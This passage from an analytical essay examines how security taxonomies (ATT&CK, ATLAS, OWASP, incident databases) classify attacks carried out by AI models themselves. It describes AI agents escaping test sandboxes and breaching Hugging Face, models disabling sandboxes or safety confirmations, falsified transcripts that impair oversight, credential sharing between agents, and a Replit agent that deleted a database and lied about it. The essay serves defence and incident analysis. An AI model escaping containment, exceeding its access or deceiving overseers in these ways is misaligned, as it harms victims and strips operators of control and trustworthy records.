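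ATT&CK can also classify damage to oversight. Version 19, released on 28 April, split ATT&CK's single tactic for avoiding defences into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). The security vendor Positive Technologies explains in *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) that Stealth covers attackers who hide while the security tools keep running, and Defense Impairment covers those who disable the tools or alter the logs. Falsified transcripts would belong under Defense Impairment, at least where the operator relies on transcripts as a log. Stealth also covers an agent that avoids notice without changing anything, a case in which CVSS has no impact to record.

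Positive Technologies adds that the split depends on the attacker's intent. A model's intent is hard to establish, but an analyst can usually see that something altered a log without knowing why.

The attacker itself is harder to place. The current version, 20, dates from 13 October and lists 182 groups and 61 campaigns, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). A model does not fit well as a group, because thousands of copies may be doing ordinary work while a few attack something. The July incident would fit better as a campaign, since it has a beginning, an end and a set of targets. Version 20 does add a campaign called "AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure", but "assisted" suggests that people were in charge.

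### ATLAS

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) has its own Escape to Host technique, AML.T0105. In the July 2026 release, the entry repeats the ATT&CK description and adds that an adversary may "escape from a container or sandbox environment via AI Systems". In its example, the adversary changes an agent's configuration to disable safety features or user confirmations, and can then run the agent's tools on the host.

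The OpenClaude flaw worked similarly, except that the model itself could turn off the sandbox. The ATLAS entry covers that case well if "adversary" can mean the model.

Other entries suggest that MITRE had someone else in mind. In the ATLAS technique "Deploy AI Agent", an adversary launches an agent in the victim's environment and may let it decide how to reach the goal. MITRE comments that this "represents a loss of control for the adversary". ATLAS therefore allows for an agent that does more than its user wanted, but the user in this entry is an attacker. An operator who launches an agent for legitimate work can lose control of it in the same way.

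MITRE also rates each technique's maturity. It rates Escape to Host as "Demonstrated" and tool poisoning, which someone has used to steal real users' emails, as "Realized". Whether the OpenAI incident should change the rating for Escape to Host depends on whether an attack inside a developer's own network counts as a real attack, a question the KEV listing also raised.

ATLAS also includes case studies, with fields for the actor, the target and the type of event. The 20 newest in the July release are 17 exercises and three incidents, and every actor is a person or an organisation. The OpenAI case isn't among them, but OpenAI disclosed its part only on 21 July.

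Adding the Hugging Face attack to ATLAS would be awkward, partly because it began as an exercise and became an incident. The actor field accepts plain text, so an editor could presumably enter the model's name. Entering "OpenAI" would be misleading. ATLAS already names three Chinese AI companies as actors in a case where Anthropic accuses them of deliberately copying Claude's abilities, so a reader might well conclude that OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face.

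A label is most useful if it helps people find a defence, and *Escape to Host* doesn't yet help much. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, connects attacks to defences through the files, processes and other artifacts that both involve. Its *Escape to Host* page repeats the ATLAS definition but lists no artifacts so far.

### OWASP's rogue agents

OWASP comes closest to naming the model as the attacker. The last entry in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025, is "Rogue Agents" (ASI10), which OWASP (2025) associates with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action".

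The short definition appears in slides by one of the list's leaders, marked as a release candidate. Sotiropoulos (2026) writes in *Agentic Security* that "compromised or malicious agents deviate from intended goals". According to the same slide, these "autonomous insider threats" may also collude, replicate themselves or hijack workflows. That wording covers the operator's own model and its cooperation with other agents. According to a later slide, a rogue agent may evade monitoring, which covers part of the damage to oversight.

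The entry is less clear about whether an outsider must be involved. Sotiropoulos gives three causes: repeated injections, behavioural drift and compromised components. Injections usually come from outsiders, and compromised components may too. Drift is the only cause that clearly needs no attacker, but it describes the July agents loosely at best, because OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the activity to persist and collaborate, and the agents were still trying to do well on their test.

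The entry's example is a better match. An agent at the software company Replit invented a maintenance task for itself and deleted a production database. Replit's chief executive said the agent then "hid it and lied about it". No outsider had steered the agent, and it apparently used access it already had. The incident would be a poor precedent for a sandbox escape, though, because the agent didn't have to break out of anything.

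The escape fits better under a second entry, Unexpected Code Execution. Its example is Auto-GPT, an early agent that reads an attacker's web page, runs a script from it and gets out of its container. A third entry, Identity and Privilege Abuse, describes credentials spreading from one agent to another until an attacker uses them. OpenAI's agents passed credentials to each other in a similar way, but no outside attacker used them. An analyst would probably need all three labels for the July incident, and two of them have examples in which the attacker is an outsider.

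"Malicious" is also a strong word for some of these cases. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the entry as agents that "act maliciously while appearing legitimate". That description hardly fits the Anthropic model that published a harmful package, since Anthropic attributed this to recklessness. "Misaligned", which OWASP also uses, would be easier to defend.

### Incident databases

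Incident databases can describe these attacks most fully, because their editors write up each event in ordinary sentences. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* covers the OpenAI case and has separate fields for the system's developer, its deployer and the parties it harmed. OpenAI appears in all three, and Hugging Face appears as a second harmed party. The entry thus shows that the company running the attacker was also one of its victims, which the other schemes miss.

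The field for implicated AI systems is more confusing because it lists the attacker, the test and the victim's servers together. It includes GPT-5.6 Sol, an unidentified pre-release model, ExploitGym, OpenAI's testing infrastructure and Hugging Face's production infrastructure, and a reader has to use the description to tell which is which. Only the editor's notes record that the agents coordinated through infrastructure they had created.

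The OECD's monitor automatically collects and classifies news reports. Its summaries are AI-generated, and the OECD warns readers not to treat them as its official views. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* describes the Anthropic case as a "malfunction" due to misconfigured test environments.

The label "malfunction" is partly right, because the environments were misconfigured and the word at least implies that no outsider was responsible. But the testers had told the models to break into a computer, and the models did so competently, against the wrong targets. The label also omits that Opus 4.7 recognised a real company and carried on. Someone who read only this entry would fix the network settings and might not ask why the model continued.

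The monitor labels the OpenAI case differently in each entry. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), dated 21 July, attributes the attack to a "malfunction during testing". A week later, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) calls it "malfunction or misuse", although misuse would normally require a person to misuse the model. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), dated 31 July, describes a failure of containment.

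These entries overlap heavily, so anyone counting incidents in the monitor could count this one three times. The label for what the AI was doing is also unreliable. It is "goal-driven organisation" for the OpenAI case, which is vague but defensible, and "event/anomaly detection" for the Anthropic case, although the Claude models were trying to break into computers.

### Whether the label should include the attacker

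Arguably, none of this matters much, because a weakness is the same whoever exploits it. JFrog's fix for CVE-2026-66384 should work equally well against a criminal and a model. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, an article from a service that tracks attacks for defenders, takes roughly this view of the July incident. It calls the techniques "mundane" and says the new element was the speed and autonomy of the operator, "human or model".

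Hugging Face's experience supports this argument. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that when the company disclosed the break-in, it knew an autonomous agent system was responsible but not which model was behind it. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events but still needed OpenAI to identify the model five days later. Until then, a classification that depended on the attacker's identity would have been little use, but the company could label what the attacker did straight away.

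There is also evidence that the existing labels cover a wide range of AI-enabled attacks. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. All 13,873 malicious actions they recorded matched a category in version 18 of ATT&CK.

But the same study shows that ATT&CK had no identifier for an AI agent linking the steps of an attack together and deciding what to do next. That use of an agent set apart the highest-risk actor, an espionage group that had set up Claude to carry out much of its campaign autonomously. The group got the maximum score of 100 on Anthropic's risk scale with only 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts had used more.

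Others think the attacker's identity should change how people respond. The research firm Forrester writes that in the OpenAI case "the intent matters more than the techniques used" and stresses that no human directed the models. The security vendor Adversa AI advises companies to treat autonomous models as adversaries with an insider's abilities. It also recommends monitoring whole chains of an agent's actions instead of single calls, and giving non-human accounts as little access as possible.

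MITRE's list of defences in ATLAS shows why the choice of label can matter. One defence, which makes sense against prompt injection, is to restrict an agent's tools once untrusted data enters its context, in case the data contains planted instructions. If nobody has planted anything, the restriction may never apply. The restriction might have helped in July if OpenAI had treated messages from other agents as untrusted, but an operator worried about outsiders could easily overlook those messages.

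Two other defences in ATLAS apply even when there is no outside attacker. One isolates agents' tools and data sources from each other and limits their network access. The other trains the model to keep its actions within its assigned task. An operator that classified the July incident as prompt injection might try these last.

The attacker's identity also affects which techniques are common. Guru and colleagues found relatively little container escape in their data, and only 54 of the 832 accounts used a model to move between machines inside a network. OpenAI's agents did both within days. The difference makes sense because agents, unlike criminals working from laptops, often start in a container. The study also covers only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail. An operator that used these figures to set priorities for its agents' machines would rank container escape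 too low.

Even the SANS article gives advice that depends on where the attacker starts. It recommends isolating test systems and agent sandboxes from production credentials and the open internet, on the assumption that agents will find any weakness left in them. A company that expected only outside attackers would have less reason to pay for this isolation.

The case for leaving the attacker out is convincing for CWE, because a separate version of CWE-22 for models would lengthen the list without changing how anyone repairs the flaw. The case is much weaker for ATT&CK, ATLAS and the incident databases, which people use to learn from attacks and choose defences.

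Forrester's emphasis on intent would be hard to build into any of these classifications. OpenAI and the outside investigators had access to the agents' reasoning but still disagreed about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Investigators can more easily establish who ran the model, what access it had and whether anyone had told it to attack that target.

### Proposals for new categories

Guru and colleagues want ATT&CK to cover attacks in which an AI links the stages, changes course in real time and acts without human intervention. In June, they reported that Anthropic was discussing such changes with MITRE. Version 20, released in October, includes what MITRE calls "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques", though MITRE's summary of the release doesn't mention those discussions.

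Categories like these would describe how OpenAI's agents worked. But they come from a study of people misusing a model, and a criminal may still have started an attack that runs without human intervention. An analyst would need some other way to record that nobody started the attack.

The study's risk score comes a little closer to treating a model as the attacker. It adds together the actor's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. Guru and colleagues chose addition because multiplying would give zero whenever one part was missing. A case can therefore get a score even when nobody intends an attack, as in their example of an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. The same reasoning could apply to a model that attacks something unprompted, although the score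 was designed for the person behind an account.

Safety researchers have categories that start with a misaligned model, such as rogue internal deployment and self-exfiltration. These describe outcomes, so an analyst could combine them with ATT&CK techniques for the individual steps. However, the July incident fits neither category.
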